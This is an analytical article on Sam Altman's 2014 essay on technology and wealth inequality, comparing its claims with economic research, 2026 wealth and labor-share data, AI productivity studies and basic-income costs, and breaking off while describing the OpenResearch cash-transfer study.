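# Sam Altman's "Technology and wealth inequality" (2014) and his later proposals for sharing the gains from AI

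## The 2014 post and the debate it joined

"Technology and wealth inequality" is an essay that Sam Altman, an American technology investor, published on his personal blog in January 2014. Altman argues that technology makes societies richer while concentrating the new wealth among fewer people, and that some intervention is probably necessary. He considers two remedies, better education and regular cash payments from the government, and is satisfied with neither. The essay is a little over a thousand words long and contains no original research. It attracts interest now mostly because Altman later became chief executive of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company that builds the kind of machine he had treated in 2014 as a remote possibility. In 2017, 2021 and 2026 he returned to the question of who should share in the gains, with a different proposal each time.

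### Altman in January 2014

Altman was 28 and known mainly among people who start or fund technology companies. He had left Stanford University without a degree to found Loopt, a phone app that showed users where their friends were. In the summer of 2005, Loopt joined the first group of companies backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor that takes on new companies in batches and gives each a small sum and a few months of advice in return for a stake. The payments company Green Dot bought Loopt in 2012, and Altman had been investing in startups and advising them since then, according to the short biography in Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016). He had also set up a $21 million venture fund with his brother and put three quarters of it into Y Combinator companies.

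Altman held a minor role at Y Combinator when he wrote the post and was not yet its president. He had joined as a part-time partner in 2011, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet Y Combinator’s Bold Whiz Kid Boss*, and *Welcome Kevin, Michael, Steve, Dalton, and Andrew*, by the firm's co-founder Paul Graham (2013), still listed him among its eight part-time partners in May 2013. The post was online by 28 January 2014, when a reader submitted it to Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion forum. On 21 February, Graham (2014) announced in *Sam Altman for President* that Altman would lead the firm from its next batch. Graham had begun recruiting him in 2012 and needed more than a year to succeed, so the two may well have settled the matter before the post appeared.

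Altman worked with startups when he wrote the post in January 2014, and it reflects that outlook. He did not co-found OpenAI until December 2015 or become its chief executive until 2019. When he wonders in the post what new jobs might replace the old ones, his examples are programmers and startups. Graham had much the same expectation. He explained the change of president at Y Combinator by saying that starting a company was becoming normal and that Y Combinator would have to grow to keep up.

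### Wealth, income and other terms

Wealth is what a person owns minus what that person owes at a given moment. Income is what a person receives over a period, usually a year. Wealth inequality is how unevenly wealth is spread across people, and income inequality is how unevenly yearly income is spread. The same person can rank very differently on wealth and income. A newly qualified surgeon with a large salary and larger student loans has a high income and negative wealth, while a retired couple who have paid off their house may have a low income and positive wealth.

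Altman's title and most of his sentences concern wealth, but his evidence covers both wealth and income. He prints a table comparing the wealth of the top 20% of Americans with that of the bottom 80%, and the wealth of the top 1% with that of everyone else. He follows it with a chart of the top 1%'s share of income, and later compares the minimum wage with average wages. Wealth inequality and income inequality often rise together, but a chart of one doesn't measure the other, because how much of a high income becomes wealth depends on how much people save and how the prices of the assets they buy change.

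Economists also divide a country's income by its source. The labor share goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. Altman uses neither term in 2014, but one of his worries is about this division. If a factory owner replaces a welder with a robot, money that the firm used to pay in wages now goes to whoever owns or sells the robot. His other worry is about gaps among people who work. He uses "leverage" to mean tools that let one person's work produce far more than it could unaided, not borrowed money, as in finance. A programmer whose product sells worldwide overnight has leverage, while a cleaner has almost none, even if both live entirely on what they earn.

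A basic income is a regular cash payment to every adult. In its standard form, it has no work requirement or means test. The version in Altman's post is looser. He would probably phase out the payment above some level of earnings, and he leaves open whether recipients should owe the government ten hours of work a week.

### The buses

Altman remarks that Americans talk about inequality a lot "when someone throws a brick through the window of a Google bus". Google, Apple and other technology companies ran private buses that carried employees from San Francisco and Oakland to offices about 40 miles south. About 6,500 people commuted this way in 2012, by the city's count. The buses picked them up at public bus stops, which the companies used for free. On 9 December 2013, activists surrounded a Google bus at its stop in San Francisco's Mission District and kept it from leaving.

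More protests followed on Friday 20 December. In *Bus stoppage*, Elmer-DeWitt (2013) described a half-hour blockade of an Apple bus in San Francisco, which he called genteel. He also described a rougher protest in West Oakland, where a protester boarded a Google bus and harassed the riders, someone broke a window, and fliers reading "Disrupt Google" littered the street. Altman presumably had this window in mind, although Elmer-DeWitt doesn't mention a brick.

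The protesters' grievance was housing. An unsigned manifesto told the riders that the people who served their coffee and minded their children were "being driven out of their neighborhoods". Elmer-DeWitt reported that average rent in San Francisco's large apartment complexes had risen nearly 12% in a year, to $3,096 a month, and that evictions were at a 12-year high as landlords used a state law, the Ellis Act, to get around the city's rent control. He attributed this only partly to technology workers. San Francisco has water on three sides and many streets of Victorian houses, many of them in landmark districts, so the growing city had little room to build except upward.

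The protesters objected to San Francisco's rents, but Altman saw the city's housing costs as a sign that the country was separating into places that technology had enriched and places that it had left without work. He compared San Francisco, where the average house cost around $1 million, with Detroit, which had filed for bankruptcy the previous July and where the average house cost less than a Chevrolet Malibu. He wrote that he would still rather own the one house in San Francisco than twenty $50,000 houses in Detroit.

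### The argument over machines and capital

People have long feared that machines will take their work, a result economists call technological unemployment. Keynes expected it to happen because people would find ways to save labor faster than they found new uses for it. The subject had revived by 2013 because unemployment had stayed high for years after the 2008 financial crisis, and because computers had begun to do things that experts had recently thought they couldn't. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as a task too complicated to reduce to rules. In 2010 Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

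In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and engineer Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations that computers could take over within "perhaps a decade or two". They first chose the 70 occupations they felt most certain about and labeled each by hand as automatable or not. They then picked nine scales for abilities that machines still lacked from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each job demands. The scales covered dexterity and work in cramped spaces, originality and the arts, and social skills such as persuasion and caring for people. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the nine scales, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of computerization. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and made up the 47%. Another 19% of employment fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and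 33% fell below 0.3.

Frey and Osborne based the 47% only on what computers might become able to do to the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. People often quote it as a forecast of job losses, but the two expressly declined to predict how many of those jobs would go or what new ones would appear. To check their model, they trained it on half of the occupations they had labeled, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. The model reproduced their labels well, so their judgments were consistent with the O\*NET scales, but only time could show whether those judgments were right.

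Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a broader argument in *The Second Machine Age*. They argued that digital technology was starting to do for mental work what the steam engine had done for muscle, and that it would bring both much greater abundance and greater economic inequality. The book came out on 20 January 2014, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Second Machine Age*, eight days before Altman's post reached Hacker News. Of the three works, it is the closest to Altman's post, which also begins with total wealth growing and being divided less equally.

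In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty drew on tax and estate records going back to the eighteenth century to argue that inequality rises of its own accord whenever the rate of return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a fortune earns 5% a year, its owner reinvests all the returns, and the economy grows by 1% a year. After thirty years the fortune is 4.3 times its original size and the economy about 1.35 times. The process is slower if owners spend their returns or divide their estates among many heirs. The mechanism does not require new technology, and this is where Piketty differs most from Altman. Altman grants in a footnote that money makes it easier to make more money, but he calls technology the overlooked cause. Piketty's book appeared in French in 2013, and the English translation came out in 2014, after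 Altman's post.

Altman names none of these authors, and it is unclear from the post whether he had read them. His only reference to earlier work is the sentence "Lots of smart people have already written about this."

### What Altman wrote

Altman begins by arguing that technology lets people create more wealth than ever but concentrates it among fewer of them. This happens because technology gives people leverage, which magnifies differences in ability and effort, and because it often replaces human jobs with machines. He says the gap will keep widening unless innovation stops, and will probably become untenable without intervention.

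Altman argues that inequality matters because people compare themselves with the richest people alive rather than with the kings of 500 years ago, so the gap feels unfair even to those whose lives have improved. He also thinks it is unfair, because someone living on the minimum wage works harder than he does. He adds that equality of opportunity requires some baseline of wealth.

Altman expects computers to take over effectively all manufacturing and most rote tasks. He has some hope because people found other jobs after the steam engine and again after the factory. He thinks better education "in the right areas" is probably the best remedy, and he considers spending on it an investment.

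Altman writes that if billions of people still cannot find work, the government will have to give them money. He gives the example of a basic income of $15,000 a year for any adult who wants it. He thinks this might end poverty, and that a safety net might lead to more startups, research and novels. But he doubts that it would do much about the feeling of inequality. His deeper reservation is that most people want to be productive, and a payment does not make them so. He concludes that teaching many more of them about technology is likely the best way to help them become productive.

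The Hacker News thread about the post, *Technology and wealth inequality* (2014), drew 158 comments. Commenters argued early on about whether the real problem was inequality or poverty.

Altman is more confident about the trend than about the remedies. He writes that whole classes of lost jobs "are never coming back" and that the rise of computers in manufacturing is something "we should assume". On remedies, he is tentative. "I don't have any great answers," he writes, "so I'll just throw out some thoughts." He says the arithmetic of the basic income works "in a way that sort of makes sense". His stated main point is that society will likely have to do something "new and uncomfortable" and should be open to ideas. That commits him to no particular policy, so the post is not a plan for a basic income.

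Altman discusses artificial intelligence in a single sentence. "If really great AI comes along, all bets are off," he writes, and he adds that for now humans "still have the market cornered on new ideas". This view was fairly common at the time. Frey and Osborne also put jobs that require original ideas among the hardest to automate, and expected computers to help scientists and engineers long before replacing them. Altman's hopes for education depend on this view, because he wants to teach people whatever they can still do better than computers. He does not discuss what schools should teach if no such skills remain.

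## Does technology concentrate wealth?

Altman gives three reasons why the wealth gap will widen: technology multiplies differences in ability and effort, a company can now sell a great product to the whole world at once, and machines replace jobs that do not come back. He concludes that the gap will become untenable, so society probably has to intervene.

Even if everything Altman writes about ability, worldwide markets and machines is true, the gap might not keep widening, because competitors copy successful products, displaced workers find other jobs, and governments tax some people and pay others. A wide gap calls for intervention only if it is unfair or harms someone, which Altman argues separately.

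### Two meanings of "exponential"

Altman writes that differences in ability and work ethic once had a linear effect on wealth and that "now it's exponential". With a linear effect, a weaver who works twice as fast has twice as much cloth to sell, while with an exponential effect, each extra unit of ability multiplies a person's wealth by the same factor. Altman offers no data for either claim, and there is no agreed scale of ability for testing them. He seems to merge two different processes.

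Compounding turns small differences in returns into large differences in wealth over time. Suppose two people each invest $10,000, and one earns 5% a year while the other earns 7%. After 40 years the first has about $70,000 and the second about $150,000, and the ratio between them keeps growing as long as both reinvest. But the starting sum can matter more than the investor's skill. Someone who invests $1,000 at 7% has about $15,000 after 40 years, while someone who invests $100,000 at 5% has about $704,000.

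The other process can happen almost at once. The economist Sherwin Rosen described it in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Rosen assumed that several mediocre performances are a poor substitute for one great one, and that a performer can reach a larger audience at little extra cost. Small differences in talent then produce large differences in earnings. Suppose 100 towns have one singer each, and 1,000 people in every town spend $10 a year on music. When all music is live, each singer takes in $10,000. Then recordings arrive. The singers' abilities and the listeners' total spending stay the same, but 80% of buyers now choose the best singer in the country, who may be only slightly better than the next. That singer takes in $800,000, and the other 99 take in about $2,000 each.

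Rosen's model fits software and entertainment, which cost almost nothing to copy, much better than it fits nursing or plumbing. In those markets, it supports Altman's point about worldwide sales but weakens his point about ability, because the winner can earn hundreds of times as much as a rival without being hundreds of times as good. Altman assumes that some people "create 10,000x more value than others", but earnings in such a market are a poor guide to what people would have produced without the large audience.

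Sellers also keep only part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. This fits Altman's concession that technology mostly benefits everyone, although 2% of a very large sum can still make a few people extremely rich.

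### Wealth and the labor share in 2026

Wealth in the United States has become more concentrated since Altman wrote in 2014. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since Federal Reserve records began in 1989. The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%. The bottom half's share was 3.5% in 1989 and peaked at 4.1% in 1992. It fell below 1% after the housing crash, because most of the bottom half's wealth is in mortgaged homes, and has only partly recovered.

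The top 1%'s share of net worth has risen quickly of late, from 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.7% a year later, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Share prices account for much of this. According to Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026), the top 1% owns about half of all stocks and mutual funds, and the average household in the top 0.1% is now worth about $204 million. Technology companies have led the market, so the pattern fits Altman's forecast, but the gains went to people who owned shares, whether or not they had built anything.

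Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the gap within the top 1% looked like a result of "very specific economic shocks" rather than a deep structural change. A fall in share prices would narrow the gap. The figures are also estimates, because the Federal Reserve surveys households only every three years and, between surveys, combines their answers with quarterly national totals, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. It assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks, so these accounts can't show whether the very richest own more AI shares than other rich households.

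Altman's worry about machines replacing workers bears more directly on the labor share. This is workers' pay and benefits divided by the value that nonfarm businesses add, in a series that begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. As a share of income in the whole economy, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% in the third quarter, which made 2026 likely to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

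Pay can rise while labor's share of income falls. If output per hour rises by 10% and pay per hour by 5%, a labor share of 60% drops to about 57%. Recent AI cannot explain most of the decline in the US labor share. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The fall sped up after the pandemic and was steepest in the past year. Barr said that changes in how statisticians assign income to labor and capital account for part of the decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. He gave three explanations from the research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and weaker bargaining power. Altman's post covers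 only the technology explanation in any detail.

### The same technology with different results

Inequality has not always risen when technology advanced quickly. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, faster than the 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Yet from 1947 to 1973 the incomes of poor and middle-income families grew about as fast as those of the rich. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the richest Americans' share of wealth fell substantially between 1929 and the late 1970s, a period that brought television, jet travel and the first computers. This record is hard to reconcile with Altman's suggestion that the disparity "has probably been growing since the beginning of technology".

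Economists have several explanations for those decades, including strong unions, high taxes on top incomes and the spread of schooling. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasize schooling. They argue that new technology raises the pay of educated workers only when demand for them grows faster than supply, and that for much of the twentieth century American high schools and colleges kept supply growing faster than demand.

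Other rich countries use the same computers and internet as the United States. In 1980 the top 1% received about 10% of income in both the United States and western Europe, according to the *World Inequality Report 2018*. By 2016 their share had reached 20% in the United States but only 12% in western Europe. Technology may have increased inequality everywhere, but taxes, wage bargaining and schools seem to have determined much of how far it rose. The comparison is less clear for wealth, since Sweden has fairly equal incomes but, by some estimates, one of the most unequal distributions of wealth in the rich world.

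### Whether AI widens gaps in skill

AI could have the opposite effect to the one Altman expected if it helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tested this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using records from 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. During text chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so it probably passed on their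 methods to beginners.

A second experiment, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), gave similar results for office writing. College-educated professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short reports and analyses 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that AI could narrow inequality, because the people who had done worst without help improved most.

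Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the reverse among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. After five months the adviser had made no difference on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start did 15 to 20% better, depending on the version of the paper, and owners who had been struggling did 8 to 10% worse. Both groups asked for advice about equally often, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, on which generic advice helped less. AI may help less skilled people mainly with work like a support agent's, which involves choosing among replies to a familiar complaint, rather than work like a shopkeeper's, which requires judging whether a plausible plan suits one particular shop.

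Access to AI is uneven too. In the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. He warned that workers with the most advanced and expensive models might pull ahead of those with basic ones. He also noted that well-paid work is more exposed to AI, so if AI mostly replaces people, the workers who rarely use it could be safer.

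These experiments don't show who gets the money. The support study measured output, not pay, and an employer whose beginners can match its experts may have less reason to pay the experts well. The company also owned the assistant that learned from its best agents. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports Barr's view that much depends on competition among AI companies. Small businesses and their workers can share in the gains if AI becomes cheap and ordinary, as the internet did. If a handful of companies dominate the market, the gains go increasingly to their owners, even if AI has made workers' skills more equal.

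### "Or innovation will stop"

Altman writes of the widening divide that "either it will keep going, or innovation will stop". The postwar decades are one counterexample, and the late 2010s and early 2020s are another. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that wealth inequality leveled off for several years in that more recent period. Innovation continued during those years, including OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020.

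Graham defended a similar view two years after Altman's post, in *Economic Inequality (Original Version)* (2016). He called himself "a manufacturer of economic inequality", because a successful startup almost by definition makes its founders rich. *The Entrepreneurship/Inequality Myth* (2016), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, soon called his views misplaced. Graham then published a revised version without some of the language that had angered readers, and thanked Altman, among others, for reading drafts.

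In the revised essay, Graham (2016) argues that people can become rich by creating wealth as well as by taking it. He says that in 1960 most of today's founders would have joined big companies or become professors, and that they are richer now because technology has made it easier to start a company that grows fast. If a government closed off the crooked ways to get rich, he argues, ambitious people would start companies instead, and their inventions would widen the differences in what people can produce. Companies would also have to pay talented employees enough to stop them leaving to found startups. He concludes that a country can eliminate great variations in wealth only by eliminating startups, and that founders would then go abroad.

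Graham's argument depends on the claim that technology grows exponentially and that differences in productivity therefore grow too. But faster technology does not by itself make the division of wealth more unequal. If one person makes 10 chairs a month and another makes 20, and a new tool doubles the output of both, the second still makes two thirds of the chairs. The second worker's share grows only if the tool helps that worker more, or if that worker can now take the other's customers. Graham regards the equality of the mid-twentieth century as an anomaly produced by a unique combination of circumstances. He also doubts that it was as great as it looks, because widespread tax avoidance may have kept much wealth out of the statistics.

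The journalist Ezra Klein, a co-founder of Vox, wrote one of the more detailed replies, which Graham (2016) answered in nine points. Klein argued that the number of startups was falling while inequality rose. Graham replied that Klein's graph counted all new businesses, most of them businesses like barber shops and gas stations, and that investment in startups had grown. Klein argued that the real concern was people who get rich from finance. Graham agreed this might deserve attention, but said critics should then attack abuses in finance instead of inequality in general. Klein also pointed to Sweden, which has many startups and less inequality than the United States. Graham answered that a country doesn't need high inequality to have startups, but must be willing to tolerate it later.

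Graham also said he did not believe that modest changes to the tax code would derail technical progress. It would take far more than that, he wrote, to change the fact that a Google founder's shares are worth billions. His position is therefore compatible with quite a lot of redistribution. He makes a good case that a country with successful startups will have some very rich people in it, but this is weaker than Altman's claim that the divide must keep growing. Altman himself needs the weaker claim, because the intervention he recommends could not work if only an end to innovation could stop the divide from growing.

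### Poverty, status and opportunity

Graham also objects that inequality is the wrong target. When the city turns off your water because you can't pay the bill, he writes, it makes no difference how much richer Larry Page is than you. He would attack poverty directly, even if that damaged some wealth, and warns that a government aiming at inequality might reduce it without helping the poor. In a shorter restatement, *Economic Inequality* (2016), he wrote that inequality "per se is not bad", since it has both good and bad causes.

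Altman had already answered this in 2014 by appealing to relative status and to equality of opportunity. There is good evidence that comparisons hurt. The economist David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median were no happier. But these employees were comparing themselves with colleagues, so the experiment doesn't support Altman's claim that most people compare themselves with the richest people alive. If people mostly compare themselves with those around them, a billionaire's growing fortune may hurt them less than a pay gap with their colleagues.

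Evidence also supports his point about opportunity. Alexander Bell and colleagues found in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019) that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. A large gap remained among children with similar math scores. Money may not be the whole reason, because growing up around inventors also mattered a great deal. Altman's demand for a baseline of wealth is closer to Graham's position than it first appears, since a country could provide a baseline and still have billionaires. Graham said he wanted a society with no poverty and perfect social mobility, in which wealth did not turn into political power. He and Altman differ mainly over whether a large gap between rich and poor would still be a problem in such a society.

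### San Francisco and Detroit

Altman's preference for one $1 million house in San Francisco over twenty $50,000 houses in Detroit was a bet that the divide would continue. On prices alone, it has not clearly paid off. The S&P Case-Shiller indices, which track repeat sales of the same houses, show prices roughly doubling in both metropolitan areas between the start of 2014 and 2024. The Detroit index includes the suburbs, but University of Michigan researchers estimated that the total value of owner-occupied homes within the city also nearly doubled between 2014 and 2022.

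An investor would therefore have had roughly $2 million in houses either way, and would probably have collected more rent in Detroit. A $50,000 house rented for $700 a month would return nearly 17% of its price each year before costs, and a $1 million house would have to rent for $14,000 a month to match it. Costs could have used up much of the difference, since twenty old houses need repairs, tenants and insurance, and Detroit's property taxes are high. The comparison is also a weak test of Altman's larger claim, because Detroit's prices had a lot of room to rise after a collapse, and a city can remain poor while its cheapest houses double in price.

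### From ability to ownership

In 2014 Altman emphasized ability and effort and mentioned the advantage of already having money only in a footnote. In "American Equity" (2017) he made that advantage part of his main argument, writing that wealth now comes from money and ideas and that "you really do need money to make money". He added that automation would by default concentrate wealth, and therefore power, "in a tiny number of hands". In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) he predicted that AI would shift still more power from labor to capital. His later account fits the 2026 figures better, since owning shares explains the recent gains at the top more directly than differences in ability do. It also changes what a remedy has to do, because better teaching can spread ability but does not give anyone a stake in a company.

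In May 2014, four months after Altman's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote about ownership in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He starts from a deliberately naive model in which people who control 1% of the world's resources and reinvest everything keep that 1% indefinitely. He then explains why the real world has not worked this way. Most income goes to wages, so the owner of 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of what the world produces. Governments tax and redistribute some of that. Owners also die, and their heirs and managers want different things.

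Christiano argued that machines able to do all human work would remove the first obstacle. Someone who owned 1% of capital would own about 1% of the machines and would also receive the income from their labor. Machines could also manage a fortune exactly as its owner wished, long after the owner's death. Redistribution might weaken if the machines gained political representation and shared their owners' values. He considered all this plausible but "very far from certain", and said he was describing what was likely, not what would be good.

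Altman expects the wealth gap to keep widening, while in Christiano's model each person's share of wealth stops changing. If all owners reinvest and earn the same return, none of them gains on the others, however able they are. The distribution of ownership when the machines arrive could then last for a very long time, and people who owned nothing at that point would no longer have wages to save from.

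## Work, education and a basic income

Most people own little and live on their wages, so how long their work stays in demand matters a great deal to them. In 2014 Altman expected computers to replace effectively all manufacturing and most rote work, while people remained better at coming up with new ideas.

Altman expected computers to take factory jobs while people kept their lead in ideas. So far, nearly the opposite has happened. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. About 12.7 million Americans worked in manufacturing in 2025, slightly more than when Altman wrote. He gave no dates, so computers may still take the factory jobs. But his hopes for education depended on people keeping their lead in ideas, and programming, one of the fields where he had hoped for new jobs, was one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI could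 do well.

Mass unemployment has not happened. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the government's jobs report, compared with 6.6% in January 2014, although hiring had stalled.

### From frivolous jobs to "outwork a GPU"

Altman discussed future jobs with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, at a 2022 seminar hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to the transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman said that people had always been wrong to predict that a technological revolution would leave no jobs, but that the AI revolution would change jobs more than any before it. He expected people to keep wanting contact with other people and to keep buying status. He said the new jobs would feel important to the people doing them, and that some would seem "quite silly and frivolous to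 us".

Markus Anderljung of GovAI asked whether Altman meant that people would stay busy with things AI could do just as well, or that customers would pay to have a human do them. Altman said he meant the first, but his reasons, such as the higher value people place on handmade goods, supported the second. People can earn a living only if customers pay for their work, which requires customers to have money. If most income goes to the owners of AI, everyone else may have to live by selling them luxuries.

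By 2022 Altman had also become more willing to predict the effects of advanced AI. In 2014 he had thought it impossible to predict what would happen if "really great AI" arrived. He now said this only of a very distant future, in which a self-aware superintelligence is exploring the universe at a significant fraction of the speed of light.

By March 2026 Altman sounded less sure. At a conference in Washington, he said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He said this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models, and added, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." He also said almost every company making layoffs blames AI, whether or not AI is the reason.

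Altman still expected people to invent new jobs eventually, but he predicted a painful adjustment over the next few years. He described entrepreneurs in India trying to build startups with no employees, using AI for the software, legal work and customer support. If they succeed, more startups may create few jobs, which would weaken one of his hopes from 2014.

### Education as the first remedy

Altman preferred education to cash because he expected it to raise GDP eventually and to make people productive, which he thought a payment would not do. At the seminar, Gale drew a related distinction between education and training, which speed up the move to a new economy, and a basic income, which cushions people against it.

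Retraining adults who have lost their jobs is the hardest test of Altman's remedy. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) followed displaced workers in Washington State and estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Most of the gain came from technical, math and science courses, and other courses brought little or nothing. This supports Altman's condition that education must be "in the right areas". But the workers chose whether to study, so those who did may have been more likely to recover their earnings anyway.

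Randomized evidence is less encouraging. The research firm Mathematica tested the main federal job-training program in 28 local areas, offering some people money for training and others only help finding a job. After two and a half years, those offered training money earned no more than the others, perhaps partly because many of the others found training elsewhere.

The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) found better results for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Some of the officials who decide on applications are more lenient than others, so luck partly determined who got help. Over ten years, workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

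Programs that train people for a particular industry have done better still. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials in which such programs raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programs select applicants for basic skills and motivation, so they might do less for a whole town that has lost its factory.

Retraining can help some people move into work that employers already need done. But Altman was thinking of billions of people, and if that many learned the same skill, the pay for it would fall. They would also need to earn back the cost of their training before AI learned the skill.

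### The $15,000 sum

Altman estimated that a basic income of $15,000 a year for every American adult would cost about $3.5 trillion, or a little over 20% of GDP. He thought it could replace existing programs worth perhaps 10% of GDP.

The first figure is about right. The United States had roughly 245 million adults in 2014, so the payments would have cost about $3.7 trillion, or 21% of that year's GDP of $17.6 trillion. The federal government spent about $3.5 trillion in total that year.

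Altman does not say which programs he would replace. The main candidates in the 2014 federal budget were these:

| | Cost in 2014 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security (pensions and disability benefits) | $850 billion | 4.8% |
| Medicare (health insurance, mainly for people over 65) | $600 billion | 3.4% |
| Medicaid (health insurance for people with low incomes) | $300 billion | 1.7% |
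| Food stamps, Supplemental Security Income, unemployment benefits and refundable tax credits | $260 billion | 1.5% |

Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid together come to almost exactly 10% of GDP. Without cuts to Medicare and Medicaid, the savings could reach only about 6% of GDP. So they could reach Altman's figure only if the government stopped paying for most of the health care it now provides to old and poor people.

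Retired people would lose heavily. The average retired worker received about $15,500 a year from Social Security in 2014, so the new payment would roughly replace the pension. But Medicare also spent about $12,000 a year per member, and the retiree would have to buy health insurance. Sick people would lose most, because a basic income doesn't rise with a person's medical costs. A year of dialysis cost Medicare nearly $90,000 per patient.

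Single parents could lose too, because Altman's payment goes only to adults. The official poverty guideline in 2014 was $11,670 for a person living alone and $19,790 for a family of three. A payment of $15,000 would lift an adult living alone out of poverty, but not a mother with two children and no other income, who would also lose food stamps and Medicaid. His suggestion that a basic income could end poverty "overnight" therefore holds for only some households. Savings on bureaucracy would be modest, since Social Security spends less than 1% of its budget on administration.

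Even after cutting existing programs worth 10% of GDP, the government would need another $1.9 trillion a year, and federal revenue was only about $3 trillion. Phasing out the payment at higher earnings, as Altman suggests, would lower the cost substantially but also reduce what people gain by earning more.

Suppose the payment shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $20,000, and so disappears at $50,000. A single worker whose pay rises from $20,000 to $30,000 loses $5,000 of the payment and, at 2014 rates, pays about $2,300 more in income and payroll taxes. The worker keeps about $2,700 of the $10,000 raise. If the payment shrinks by 25 cents per dollar instead, the worker keeps about $5,200, but the program costs more because people earning up to $80,000 receive some of the payment.

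The government could instead pay everyone in full and recover the money through higher taxes. Someone who receives $15,000 and pays $15,000 more in tax is no better or worse off, so the full $3.7 trillion overstates how much money would be redistributed. But the higher taxes would reduce the reward for extra work, just as a phase-out does. Gale told the seminar that he was more sympathetic to a basic income than most economists, but he wanted it to supplement existing benefits, not replace them. His version would protect retirees and sick people, but the government would have to raise far more money.

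### The OpenResearch study

In January 2016 Altman offered to fund a study of basic income through Y Combinator. In *Basic Income* (2016), he asked whether recipients would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, and whether they would create more economic value than they received. Y Combinator chose Elizabeth Rhodes from about 1,000 applicants to direct the research (Rowe, 2016, *Y Combinator to Initiate Pilot Study of Basic Income Project*). The team first tested the idea with a few dozen people in Oakland (Inverse, *A Five-Year Basic Income Experiment Is Happening in the U.S*) and then planned a trial with 3,000.

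The project later became a separate organization, OpenResearch. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

The participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 in 2019. A lottery chose 1,000 of them to get $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month for comparison. Nobody had to work or answer the researchers' questions to keep the money. The researchers collected data from surveys, employers' reports to state unemployment offices, and a phone app on which participants recorded how they spent their days.

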